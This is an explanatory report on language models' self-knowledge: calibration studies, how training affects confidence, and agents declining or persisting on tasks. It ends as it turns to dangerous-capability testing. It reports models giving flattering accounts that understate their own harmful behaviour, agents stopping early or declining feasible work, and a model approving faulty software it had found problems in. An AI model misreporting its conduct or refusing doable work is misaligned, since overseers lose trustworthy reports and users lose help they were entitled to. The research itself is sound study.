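With the exact questions, asking about AI in general worked about as well as asking about the model itself, and the difference of about 0.03 could easily be due to chance. The last column is partly misleading because averaging several models' answers removes some of their individual errors. In a fairer comparison, which looks at each model's answers separately, the answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so they were barely more accurate about the model that gave them.

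Other models' actual behaviour was a much better guide than anything a model said, with an average correlation of 0.53. Claude Sonnet 4 also predicted another model's behaviour better than that model did when both used the same record of its past behaviour, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19.

These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing particular for a model to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the variation was specific to each model:

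share specific to the model = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation possible given the random noise in the measurements. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, 56% of the measurable variation is specific to the model. The estimates ranged from about 4% on the skill test to about 97% on some of the tests with an airline agent. The models' failure on the airline tests is therefore better evidence of poor self-knowledge than a failure on the skill test would be.

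The strongest models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at describing themselves. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, their advantage in correlation was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest advantage is possible. Training models on records of their own behaviour helped only narrowly.

### Flattering answers

Models gave more favourable answers about themselves than about other AI systems. On the six tests where a high rate was harmful, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general. The difference was 9 points when they saw the exact questions. On the test of using forbidden tools, their predictions from a description averaged 42 points below their real rates.

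To check whether the models knew that they misbehave and concealed it, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a method from surveys on embarrassing subjects. They gave six of the models lists of behaviours and asked only how many they would engage in, so a model never had to admit to a particular one. They then compared the totals from lists with and without the harmful behaviour to work out how often each model implicitly admitted to it. These rates didn't correlate with the models' real behaviour, which suggests that the models didn't know, although the researchers say they can't fully rule out deliberate misreporting.

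Understating bad behaviour is different from underestimating competence. On the skill test, where a high score is good, models predicted higher scores for themselves than for AI in general. This is evidence against a general tendency to underrate themselves, at least in school and university subjects. It doesn't necessarily contradict Variengien's result, because a model could rate itself slightly above other AI systems and still greatly underestimate how good all of them, including itself, have become.

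The skill test also shows that models can predict little about their own accuracy from a description alone. The models mostly found the same subjects hard, and the average accuracy of the other models predicted a model's results with a correlation of 0.83. But when models predicted their own accuracy from a description, the correlation was only 0.06. It rose to 0.43 when they saw the questions, compared with 0.40 for predictions about AI in general. Only about 4% of the variation was specific to each model, so this test can't show whether models know their own particular strengths.

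Blandfort and Pawar, like Variengien, think models draw on a shared picture of AI assistants that they learned from text. This fits their finding that models give similar answers about themselves and describe other models nearly as well as themselves. Post-training may make models rate their own conduct above that of other systems by teaching them to present themselves as well behaved. An outdated picture of AI would not have this effect by itself.

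### Denying what they can do

Models can also be wrong about which facts they know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested this because analysts want to use language models to try out investment strategies on past data. A model that already knows what happened next has an unfair advantage, so analysts need to know whether they can trust what it says it knows.

A language model's account of its own capabilities can be wrong. A model might, for example, deny knowing a fact and then answer a question about it correctly.

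Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly but claims to know the answers to only 40. Even if it is right about all 40, it also answered 40 of the other 60 correctly. It may claim to know an answer only when it is certain, and some of its other correct answers may be good guesses, so it would not always be wrong to deny knowing them.

A language model could falsely deny knowing something because its beliefs about itself are outdated. If it assumes its training text ended earlier than it did, it would deny knowing about events after the assumed date, even if it could answer questions about them. These false denials should then be most common for the newest facts it learned.

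Denials of thoughts or other mental states are harder to check. In some experiments, researchers add the activity pattern for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's internal workings and ask whether it notices anything unusual. A model might say no because it can't detect the change, or because it has learned that an AI should deny having thoughts. Shiller (*LLM Introspection*, 2026) repeated such experiments on a wide range of models and examined how these denials relate to correct answers. He called the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection, so the experiments are weak evidence that models can observe their own workings.

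If the outdated-self-image explanation is right, models should also misjudge their tools and working time. Early chatbots couldn't search the web or run programs, so a newer model that can do both might wrongly say that it can't. Most written accounts of how long programming jobs take are about people, so a model might estimate that a job will take it several days and then finish in an hour. Developers could test both predictions by comparing a model's answers with the tools they have connected and the time it takes to finish.

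## Does training for modesty make models understate their abilities?

Training for modesty could make models understate their abilities, but most of the evidence points the other way. In a comparison of six open models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, the trained versions were more overconfident. But some models give lower estimates of their own performance than others that perform equally well, and differences in training are a plausible reason.

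Training could make a model too modest only if developers, or the people who rate answers for them, rewarded humble wording. The model would then learn to hedge when it is unsure, and the habit would spread to questions it can answer well. People seem to form a similar habit, since Japanese students stayed modest out of habit until experimenters paid them to be accurate.

Training for modesty might change only what a model reports, or it might also lower the model's own estimate of its ability. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems but reports an expected score of 70%. If it still accepts bets that are worth taking only when its chance of success is above 80%, it has probably understated its estimate. If it turns those bets down, it may have underestimated itself.

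### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. In their honesty standards, neither company asks its models to sound less able than they are.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". A model that denied knowing something it knew would violate this principle.

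Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec encouraged some hedging. The February 2025 version included "Express uncertainty" as a default that users could easily override, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. But in the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also warned against "excessive qualifications" where there is no real moral dispute. For example, if a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the approved answer is "Yes, of course they should!", and the answer to avoid begins by calling this a complex question.

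The same version has an example closer to scripted modesty. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, one approved reply is that it has no opinions on the subject. This reply disclaims opinions rather than skill, but a model might learn from such examples to play down other things about itself.

Anthropic's description, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), states that the constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its explanation that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them "both about themselves and about the world", and lists "calibrated" among the qualities it asks for. Calibration rules out understating one's abilities as well as overstating them.

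These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models actually behave. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the new version. In an earlier evaluation, it scored its later GPT-5 models in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance, with improvements in honesty and transparency.

Companies could also accidentally teach caution when they ask for accuracy. The people checking a model's replies may penalise confident false answers, which are obvious mistakes, but ignore an unnecessary "I may be wrong" on a correct answer because it looks harmless. The model can then avoid penalties by hedging everywhere.

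### What training rewards

When developers train a model on people's preferences between replies, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences and gives each reply a score. The developers then adjust the language model so that it produces replies with higher scores, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the best result under the usual version of this method is:

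new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

Here β sets how strongly the developers hold the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model initially words half its answers confidently and half humbly, and confident wording adds 2β to the score. Training then multiplies the odds of confident wording by e², or about 7.4, so the model will word about 88% of its answers confidently. If humble wording had the same advantage, 88% of the answers would be humble. A fairly small preference in the reward model for either wording can therefore become a strong habit.

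*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a finding by Jixuan Leng and colleagues (2025) that reward models often favour answers that express high confidence, whether or not the answers are correct. Michael and colleagues suggested that reward models may have learned this from human raters.

Training on preferences could also make a model more confident even if nobody prefers confident wording. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe work by Jiancong Xiao and others on "preference collapse", in which the model concentrates on the answer people prefer and ignores alternatives that may be correct. It then gives its chosen answer too high a probability.

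Tests that reward guessing may have a similar effect. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025) argued that training teaches models to answer, even wrongly, rather than say they don't know. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so it should always guess.

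This kind of scoring rewards models for answering, whether or not they sound sure. A model could add "this is a guess" to every doubtful answer and still get full marks. But the warning earns no credit, so the scoring doesn't train the model to judge when a warning is appropriate.

### Confidence before and after training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the combined effect of these pressures. They compared two developer-released versions of each of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The base version had only learned to predict text, and the other had also been through instruction training, which is part of post-training. The researchers gave both versions multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects.

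They tested the trained version with and without the chat template, to distinguish the effect of the training from the effect of the conversation format. They measured confidence in four ways, and averaging their results over the six models gives these calibration errors, in percentage points:

| Measure of confidence | Base model | After instruction training | With chat template as well |
|---|---|---|---|
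| Probability of the answer letter | 6 | 19 | 22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked about an answer | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| Stated percentage | 39 | 55 | 61 |
| Choice from "very low" to "very high" | 34 | 45 | 50 |

Instruction training made calibration much worse on every measure, although it raised accuracy from 68% to 72%. The chat template added a smaller error.

Calibration error doesn't distinguish confidence that is too high from confidence that is too low, so these figures alone don't rule out underconfidence. But for the last three measures, the researchers asked about all four possible answers to each question, one at a time. Only a quarter of the answers were right, so a model that gave every answer a 0% chance of being right would have an error of 25 points. The errors of 45 to 61 points in the last two rows must therefore come mainly from confidence that was too high.

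The worst case for the answer letters shows the same thing. With the chat template, the trained version of Gemma 3 4B got 42% of the questions wrong and had a calibration error of 42 points, as expected if it was almost certain of every answer it chose.

This is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary instruction training makes models underconfident on factual questions. But the researchers compared models that had all of the training with models that had none, so part of the training could still have encouraged humble wording and been outweighed by stronger pressures. The questions were also fairly hard for these models. Models tend to be underconfident on easy tests, so a test on which they scored 95% would be better for detecting needless doubt.

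The chat template made Maczan's small models produce more disclaimers about being an AI, but in Sanz-Guerrero's experiment it raised the average error in stated percentages. The two experiments used different sets of models, but they suggest that a format can make a model sound humble about itself without making it less overconfident about its answers.

### More trust in its own answers

A modest person might trust an answer less because it was her own. The women in Exley and Kessler's experiments, for example, were harsher than men about their own maths and science results but not about other people's. Language models, by contrast, seem to be biased in favour of their own answers.

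Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same question and answer, with the answer either as the assistant's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of "true", 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for verbal ratings.

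On stated percentages, the bias was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it was 8 to 22 points, depending on the measure. The researchers also found the bias on maths problems, on questions designed to catch common misconceptions, and on questions without a list of options.

On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's reply in turn, so most of the answers labelled as the model's own were ones it would not have chosen. Since only one option can be right, the four confidence ratings should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to come from the model, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared to come from the user. The models were overconfident in both cases, but more so about answers labelled as their own.

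Two possible explanations for this result don't involve modesty. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think a model implicitly assumes it had a good reason for anything it wrote. The wording of the questions may also have contributed, because the prompt for percentages asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. People might respond differently to those phrases too.

Models can still look underconfident, depending on how researchers ask about their confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions, then excluded one because its answer was disputed. DeepSeek answered 90.9% of the remaining 99 correctly. When it gave its confidence together with each answer, its calibration error was only 3 points. When the researchers asked in a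 second request whether the same answers were correct, its average confidence was 77.6%, about 13 points below its accuracy.

If DeepSeek had learned a general habit of modesty, its confidence should have been too low both times. The second request may have made the answer look like someone else's, which would fit Sanz-Guerrero's results, or it may simply have prompted the model to look for mistakes. Even when Meyer and colleagues only reworded the question, keeping its meaning, the two models' ratings of the same answers moved by an average of 4 to 8 points.

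Meyer and colleagues also found that automatic marking can hide underconfidence. A computer initially put DeepSeek's accuracy at 86%, partly because it rejected correct answers such as "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell". With that figure, DeepSeek would have looked about 8 points underconfident in the second request instead of 13. Other studies may have missed some underconfidence for the same reason.

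### Playing a less able character

A model's stated confidence can fall with little change in its accuracy. Xu and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to play an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In each role, the model estimated how many of ten science questions it could answer correctly, and answered them in a separate request. The models gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laymen, but their accuracy hardly changed.

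Xu and colleagues also asked the models to play characters of different races, genders and ages. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores in all of these roles, and gave lower estimates when playing women than when playing men. GPT-4o's estimates were much closer to its accuracy and varied little with the character.

An AI assistant is also a kind of character that developers teach a model to play. If they made that character humble, it might similarly give low estimates of its abilities without any change in the model's skill. The persona experiments show that this is possible.

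These experiments don't show that models underestimate themselves. An actor playing a bad chess player should say he expects to lose, even if he is a grandmaster. Similarly, a model told to play a layman is right to predict a layman's score. Its mistake is answering the questions as well as it normally would. The experiments also changed only the instructions, so they provide no evidence about whether training would have a lasting effect on a model that is not playing a role.

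### Hedged wording

Some apparent modesty may come from people and models using the same words differently. If a model writes that an answer is "possible", a reader may infer a lower probability than the model assigns to it.

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* compares the two using a list of 115 expressions of uncertainty. The researchers took a numerical value for each expression from earlier psychological studies, with an average of 336 human ratings per expression. For example, people rated "toss-up" at 50% and "definite" at 99%. They then asked models to use such expressions in their answers and checked how often the answers were right.

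They used the results to work out a separate set of values for each model. In the simplest case, where every answer contains one expression and there are plenty of examples, the best value for an expression is the share of correct answers among those containing it. If a model says "possible" in 200 answers and 150 are right, "possible" means 75% when that model uses it. For rare expressions, the researchers also took into account the values of expressions with similar meanings.

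Models have often used words like "possible" with much less doubt than people do. Suppose readers take "possible" to mean 40%, but the model is right 75% of the time when it uses the word. Readers will then underestimate the chance that its answer is right by 35 percentage points. The model may not have underestimated anything, since its own estimate could have been 75%, but it has still understated its confidence to those readers.

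A reader who knew the model's habits could correct for this, but only if the model used the words consistently, and GPT-4o did not always do so. On a set of school maths problems, the values people assign to its words were worse than chance at identifying its correct answers, so answers that sounded more doubtful were, if anything, more likely to be right.

These results show what hedges mean when a model uses them, but not how often it hedges unprompted, because the researchers prompted the models to express uncertainty with a list of expressions and five worked examples. The experiment also did not compare models before and after fine-tuning, so the difference between human and model usage could have come from the pretraining text.

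The models were about as accurate on the maths problems when asked to hedge as when they were not, so hedged wording is poor evidence that a model is less capable.

### Declining questions it could answer

Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know", for example by finding questions it gets wrong and teaching it to decline them. If the model can't tell those questions from ones it would get right, it could also start declining questions it can answer.

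Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 training questions correctly, and its developers teach it to decline the other 30. If it can tell perfectly which questions it would get wrong, it will decline only those in future. If it can't tell at all, the best it can learn is to decline 30% of questions at random, including about 21 of every 70 it would have got right. Most models should fall in between, since their confidence usually distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

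A model can also decline questions it would probably get right without misjudging itself. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know" and minus k points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − k(1 − p) points on average, so it should answer only when:

p > k / (1 + k)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and declining to answer earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, it should answer only when its chance is above 90%. Under the 9-point penalty, a model with an 85% chance on each of 100 questions should decline them all, even though it would have got about 85 right. It has judged its ability correctly and declines because a wrong answer loses so many points.

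To find out whether training has made a model doubt itself too much, researchers should make it answer the questions it declined. Suppose the penalty for wrong answers is set so that the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. If it gets 60% of the declined questions right, it was reasonable to decline most of them. If it gets 95% right, it was too cautious, even by its developers' standard.

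Low confidence ratings can have the same effect after training. Some applications, for example, might show only answers that a model rates above 80%. In the experiment by Meyer and colleagues, rewording the question about confidence moved between 4% and 9% of answers across that threshold. DeepSeek's ratings in the second request were also much too low on average, so an application that relied on them would probably have withheld some correct answers.

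### An experiment to test the hypothesis

The best support for the modesty hypothesis comes from comparing models that perform equally well. On Sánchez's chart quiz, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol were equally accurate, but Claude's average confidence was about 9 points lower. Question difficulty cannot explain this gap. Differences in training may explain it, but they need not include a reward for modesty. For example, Anthropic might have trained Claude on harder questions, where lower confidence was appropriate.

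Recent models' low guesses about their general ability are weaker evidence that training for modesty makes models understate their abilities, because an outdated picture of AI would also explain those guesses. Some training plausibly makes some models too modest, but this is unlikely to be the usual effect.

A developer could test the hypothesis by training several copies of one base model on the same questions and correct answers, changing only the wording of the answers. One group of copies would train on plainly worded answers. A second would train on answers with humble phrases added only for questions that the base model often gets wrong, and a third on answers that all include humble phrases. Each group would get the same amount of training, so any difference between them should come from the humble wording.

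The second group is the most important because it would show whether a habit of hedging learned on hard questions spreads to easy ones. The developer would test it on new questions that the plainly worded copies almost always get right. If the second group hedged more on these than the first, the habit would have spread. The third group would show how strong the effect could become if developers rewarded humility indiscriminately.

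Besides comparing wording, the developer should have each copy state its chance of success as a percentage, choose whether to accept bets on its answers, and rate both its own answers and identical ones from another model. If the humble copies stated lower percentages but accepted the same bets, the training would have taught them to understate their estimates. If they also turned down good bets, the training might have lowered the estimates themselves, or it might have made the copies more averse to risk. Lower ratings for all answers would suggest general caution, while lower ratings for only their own would be closer to modesty.

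Each group needs several copies because two training runs can produce somewhat different models by chance. Suppose average confidence varies between copies trained the same way with a standard deviation of 3 points. With five copies in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be 3 × √(2/5), or about 1.9 points. The experiment could then probably detect an effect of 5 points, but not one of 2 points. Using small open models would make the experiment affordable, and the developer could repeat it on a larger model if the humble copies were underconfident.

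## Does a low estimate of its own ability change what a model does?

A low estimate can make a language model decline work it could have done. Researchers have made models withhold more answers by lowering the models' internal confidence, and by training them on remarks expressing a feeling of incompetence. Without such interventions, models working on long tasks seldom give up on something feasible, and much more often continue with something impossible.

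### When a task is worth attempting

The rule for deciding whether to answer a question also applies to longer tasks. If success earns G dollars, failure costs L dollars and declining earns nothing, a task is worth attempting when the chance of success, p, is high enough:

p > L / (L + G)

With a gain and a loss of $1 each, the threshold is 50%. A model that follows this rule can still make bad decisions if its estimate of p is wrong:

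| True chance | Estimate | Decision | Average result | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | Decline | Earns nothing instead of 20 cents | 20 cents |
| 40% | 55% | Attempt | Loses 20 cents instead of nothing | 20 cents |
| 90% | 60% | Attempt | Earns 80 cents | None |

An error in a model's estimate of its ability matters only when it changes the model's decision. The last model underestimates itself the most but loses nothing, because its estimate is still above the threshold.

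Experience is also less likely to correct a model that declines too many tasks than one that attempts too many and visibly fails, because a declined task leaves no result to show whether the model would have completed it.

### Contracts for programming tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models could learn from such experience. In their contract experiment, a model received nine offers in a row, each with $1 to win or lose, and could look back at its earlier decisions and results. The researchers used tasks that all the models could solve and tasks that none could, in all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of the two types. Half of the contracts were therefore solvable, so a model that accepted all or none of them would earn nothing on average. A model that judged every contract correctly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

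The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts and were earning much more by the ninth. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and continued to earn about nothing. Every model still predicted that it would succeed at more than half of the tasks.

Profits rose even though most models became only slightly better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model ranks 100 contracts by its chance of success, and the top half contains 35 of the 50 solvable ones. If it accepts everything, it earns $50 and loses $50. If it accepts only the top half, it earns $35 and loses $15, for a profit of $20. The model's ranking, and therefore its AUROC, is the same in both cases, but it couldn't profit from that ranking while it accepted everything.

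Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions matched their stated estimates. For each amount of money a model had made so far, they looked for the cut-off in its estimated chance of success that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. They also implied that the models gave losses more weight than gains. For example, a model that accepts only when its estimate is above 70% treats a 70% chance of gaining $1 as balancing a 30% chance of losing $1, so a lost dollar counts about 2.3 times as much as a gained one. The researchers concluded that the models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates, and did badly because the estimates were too high.

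Three problems weaken this evidence that estimates guide decisions. The models gave the estimate and the decision in the same reply, so they may have made the decision fit the number they had just written. A cut-off can also match decisions even if the estimates have no influence. If a model accepts 95% of contracts, a cut-off of zero, which predicts that it accepts every contract, is right 95% of the time. Finally, the instructions included a warning against overconfidence but none against excessive caution, so some of the increase in declined contracts may have come from the models following that warning.

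### Confidence shown by choices

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used two games that never required models to state their confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose past results it had seen, and the pair aimed to get as many right as possible. A model should pass a question when the teammate is more likely to get it right. If the teammate is right 70% of the time, for example, the model should keep only the questions it has more than a 70% chance of getting right.

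Most recent models were more likely to pass a question to a teammate if they had got it wrong in an earlier test, but the relationship was weak. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as question length, the highest correlation for any model was about 0.3. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better with a teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone, by 5 points on one set of questions and 9 on another.

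The models also relied on misleading clues. Several passed on factual questions more often when the question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. They underestimated this particular ability, and so passed on questions they could have answered.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the experiments, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little. The pattern was similar when models had no teammate and could skip questions instead, so misjudging the teammate probably doesn't explain it. But a model with accurate estimates of its ability may still skip too many questions because it requires too much certainty before answering.

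The Second Chance Game tested whether a model could predict its own answer. The model saw a question from the earlier test, was told that its previous answer was wrong, and had to give a different one without seeing the first. To succeed, it had to predict its usual answer and avoid it. Ackerman compared this with a version in which the model was told only that its answer had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best about half as often as perfect self-prediction would require. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both sets of questions that Ackerman couldn't explain by a simpler strategy, such as choosing at random.

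### Lowering a model's confidence

A stronger test is to change a model's confidence and see whether its behaviour changes too. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this with Google's Gemma 3 27B in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Using questions the model had answered correctly, they measured how its internal activity differed between those where it strongly preferred answering to declining and those where the preference was weak. They then added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 new questions.

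| | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy on the rest | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Right answers per 100 questions | about 20 | about 50 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | about 14 | about 43 |

Lowering the model's confidence reduced its right answers by about 30 per 100 questions and its wrong answers by about 29. If each right answer earned $1 and each wrong one cost $1, the profit would be about the same either way. If wrong answers cost less than that, the low-confidence version would be too cautious.

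The researchers attribute about two thirds of the effect to changes in confidence, and most of the rest to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The two are difficult to separate here because the researchers defined confidence partly by how little the model favoured declining, so they may have directly altered its tendency to decline.

Training can have a similar effect. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained open models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Some models learned reactions written from the belief of being incapable, and others learned reactions to the same events written from the belief of being capable. The "incapable" models were about three to six times as likely to say "I don't know" to factual questions that they answered correctly.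 The researchers had predicted this result, which held in all five sets of models they tested.

This experiment shows that how a model learns to talk about itself can affect whether it shares what it knows, even if the training text is unrelated to factual questions. This makes it more plausible that modest wording could spread to a model's behaviour. But reactions that express incompetence are much more negative than ordinary modesty. The comparison was also with models trained to seem capable, so part of the difference may come from those models declining to answer less often than usual.

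Stated confidence is also related to these decisions. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in an answer, then asked them in a later request to either show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The models were not told about this choice before giving their ratings. The ratings usually predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC up to 0.26 higher. A low rating may therefore be a better sign that a model will withhold an answer than that the answer is wrong.

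Models don't always adjust their decisions to the stakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered one point for a right answer and varied the penalty for a wrong one from 0.1 to 100 points. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, including very hard ones where they stated much lower confidence. They would have lost far fewer points if a separate program had applied the decision rule to their stated confidence.

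Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that a model may be able to act on its confidence but fail to calculate how much it needs, which could explain the difference. Kumaran and colleagues told their models to be cautious or gave them an exact confidence threshold, while Wang and colleagues' models had to work out a threshold from the penalty.

### Do agents give up too early?

The clearest case of an agent stopping early because of a wrong estimate involves the space left in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. An engineering post by Anthropic describes "context anxiety", in which some models start to wrap up their work as they approach their estimated limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that the engineers had to restart it repeatedly with a clear window and notes from the previous session. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not do this.

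According to fischerafael's *The model that learned to worry*, the software company Cognition reported that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated its remaining space, giving precise but wrong figures. This led the model to take shortcuts and finish too soon, as one would expect from low confidence, although it was underestimating its resources rather than its skill.

Other examples are harder to interpret. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which tested AI agents on scientific research, describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max proposed a hypothesis and then announced that it was stopping. It had worked for about 65 seconds and written no experiment code, and it scored zero. It also said it was ready for its next instruction, so it may have stopped to wait for a user, as a chatbot normally does, and not because it doubted that it could do the rest.

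A model can also decline a feasible task because the task is beyond its ability. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 solvable mechanics problems and a version of each with an impossible detail. The open model gpt-oss-120b declined 14 of the solvable problems as too difficult to compute by hand. It had solved only 11 of 52 easier problems, while most of the other models had solved at least 45, so its low estimate of its ability was probably justified. The other 13 models rarely declined a solvable problem.

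Warning models that some tasks may be impossible can make them solve fewer feasible ones. Yang and Wang retested four models with "flawed" as a possible verdict and asked them to explain any defect. Three models rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones. The new instructions changed several things, so doubt about whether the problems were solvable may not be the only cause. Researchers could test whether reassurance has the opposite effect by giving agents the same feasible tasks with and without a truthful statement that someone has already completed them.

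Agents more often attempt tasks they should decline than decline tasks they could do. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents wrongly claimed that a solvable task had no plan in 1 of 1,440 attempts, but recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task to carry out and one to leave alone. The best model handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and models had more trouble leaving tasks alone than carrying them out.

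In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), Cheng, Cai and colleagues removed tools that agents needed for their tasks, such as a payment system. Nine models carried on with 24% to 74% of these impossible tasks. The two that stopped most reliably, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, also completed the fewest of the original tasks, about 51% and 50%, compared with 57% to 60% for the others. They may have declined some feasible tasks, or they may have attempted them and failed.

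*BAGEN* (2026) tested a policy of stopping whenever an agent expects to fail. The policy saved 28% to 64% of the tokens that models would have spent on failed attempts, but it also lowered their overall success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on the value of a finished task compared with the cost of the computing.

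### Belief and effort in people

In psychology, self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do a particular task. Albert Bandura, who introduced the idea in 1977, argued that higher self-efficacy improves performance because people who expect to succeed take on more, work harder and persist after setbacks.

People with high self-efficacy tend to perform better, but this could be because skilled people know they are skilled. Experimenters have therefore tried to change the belief without changing the skill. In 1979, Robert Weinberg, Daniel Gould and Allen Jackson had students compete to see who could hold out a leg longest. Students who thought their rival had an injured knee lasted longer than those who thought he was a track athlete. This may be because they felt more confident, or just because losing to someone with an injured knee would have been more embarrassing.

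Daniel Cervone and Philip Peake avoided that problem in 1986. They asked people whether they could solve more or fewer puzzles than an apparently random number, then asked how many they could solve. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates and persisted longer at the puzzles. The number contained no information about their ability, so this is good evidence that a higher estimate can increase persistence.

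Jeffrey Vancouver and his colleagues found that higher self-efficacy can also lower performance. In an experiment they reported in 2002, 87 students played Mastermind, a game of working out a hidden code from clues. The researchers raised the self-efficacy of about half the students, who then did worse in the next game. In a second study, students with higher self-efficacy were too sure that they had interpreted the clues correctly and made more logical errors. Vancouver and Laura Kendall later found that university students studied less and got lower marks when they felt more capable than usual before an exam.

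These findings are compatible with Bandura's if self-efficacy affects both whether people try and how much effort they make. A student who thinks an exam is hopeless may not study at all. If she thinks she can pass, she has a reason to study, but the more capable she feels, the less work she may think she needs. If she needs 30 hours and expects 20 to be enough, she will stop too soon. In a 2008 study by Vancouver and colleagues, people playing a computer game put in little effort when their self-efficacy was very low, much more once success seemed possible, and gradually less as they became more confident.

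Bandura accepted that some doubt can encourage people to prepare, but he and Edwin Locke argued in 2003 that the evidence as a whole showed that self-efficacy improves performance. But a 2013 review by Traci Sitzmann and Gillian Yeo combined studies that followed the same people over time and found that good performance raised self-efficacy more than self-efficacy raised later performance. The effect of self-efficacy on later performance was close to zero after the reviewers accounted for steady improvement with practice.

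Underestimation is likely to do the most harm when it stops someone from trying, while milder doubt may lead to better preparation. Models might also benefit from some doubt. When Anthropic's engineers used Claude to test software, it sometimes found real faults but decided they were unimportant and approved the work.

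## Why does unreliable self-assessment weaken tests for dangerous capabilities?

Unreliable self-assessment can hide a model's abilities or make it seem to have ones it lacks. AI developers test new models for skills that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and use the results to decide what safeguards each model needs. These tests mostly measure what a model does, but evaluators sometimes ask a model what it can do, let it choose what to attempt and submit, use other models to write or mark the tests, or ask staff how much AI speeds up their work. Each of these methods makes the result depend partly on a model's or a person's self-assessment.

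### What the tests decide

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

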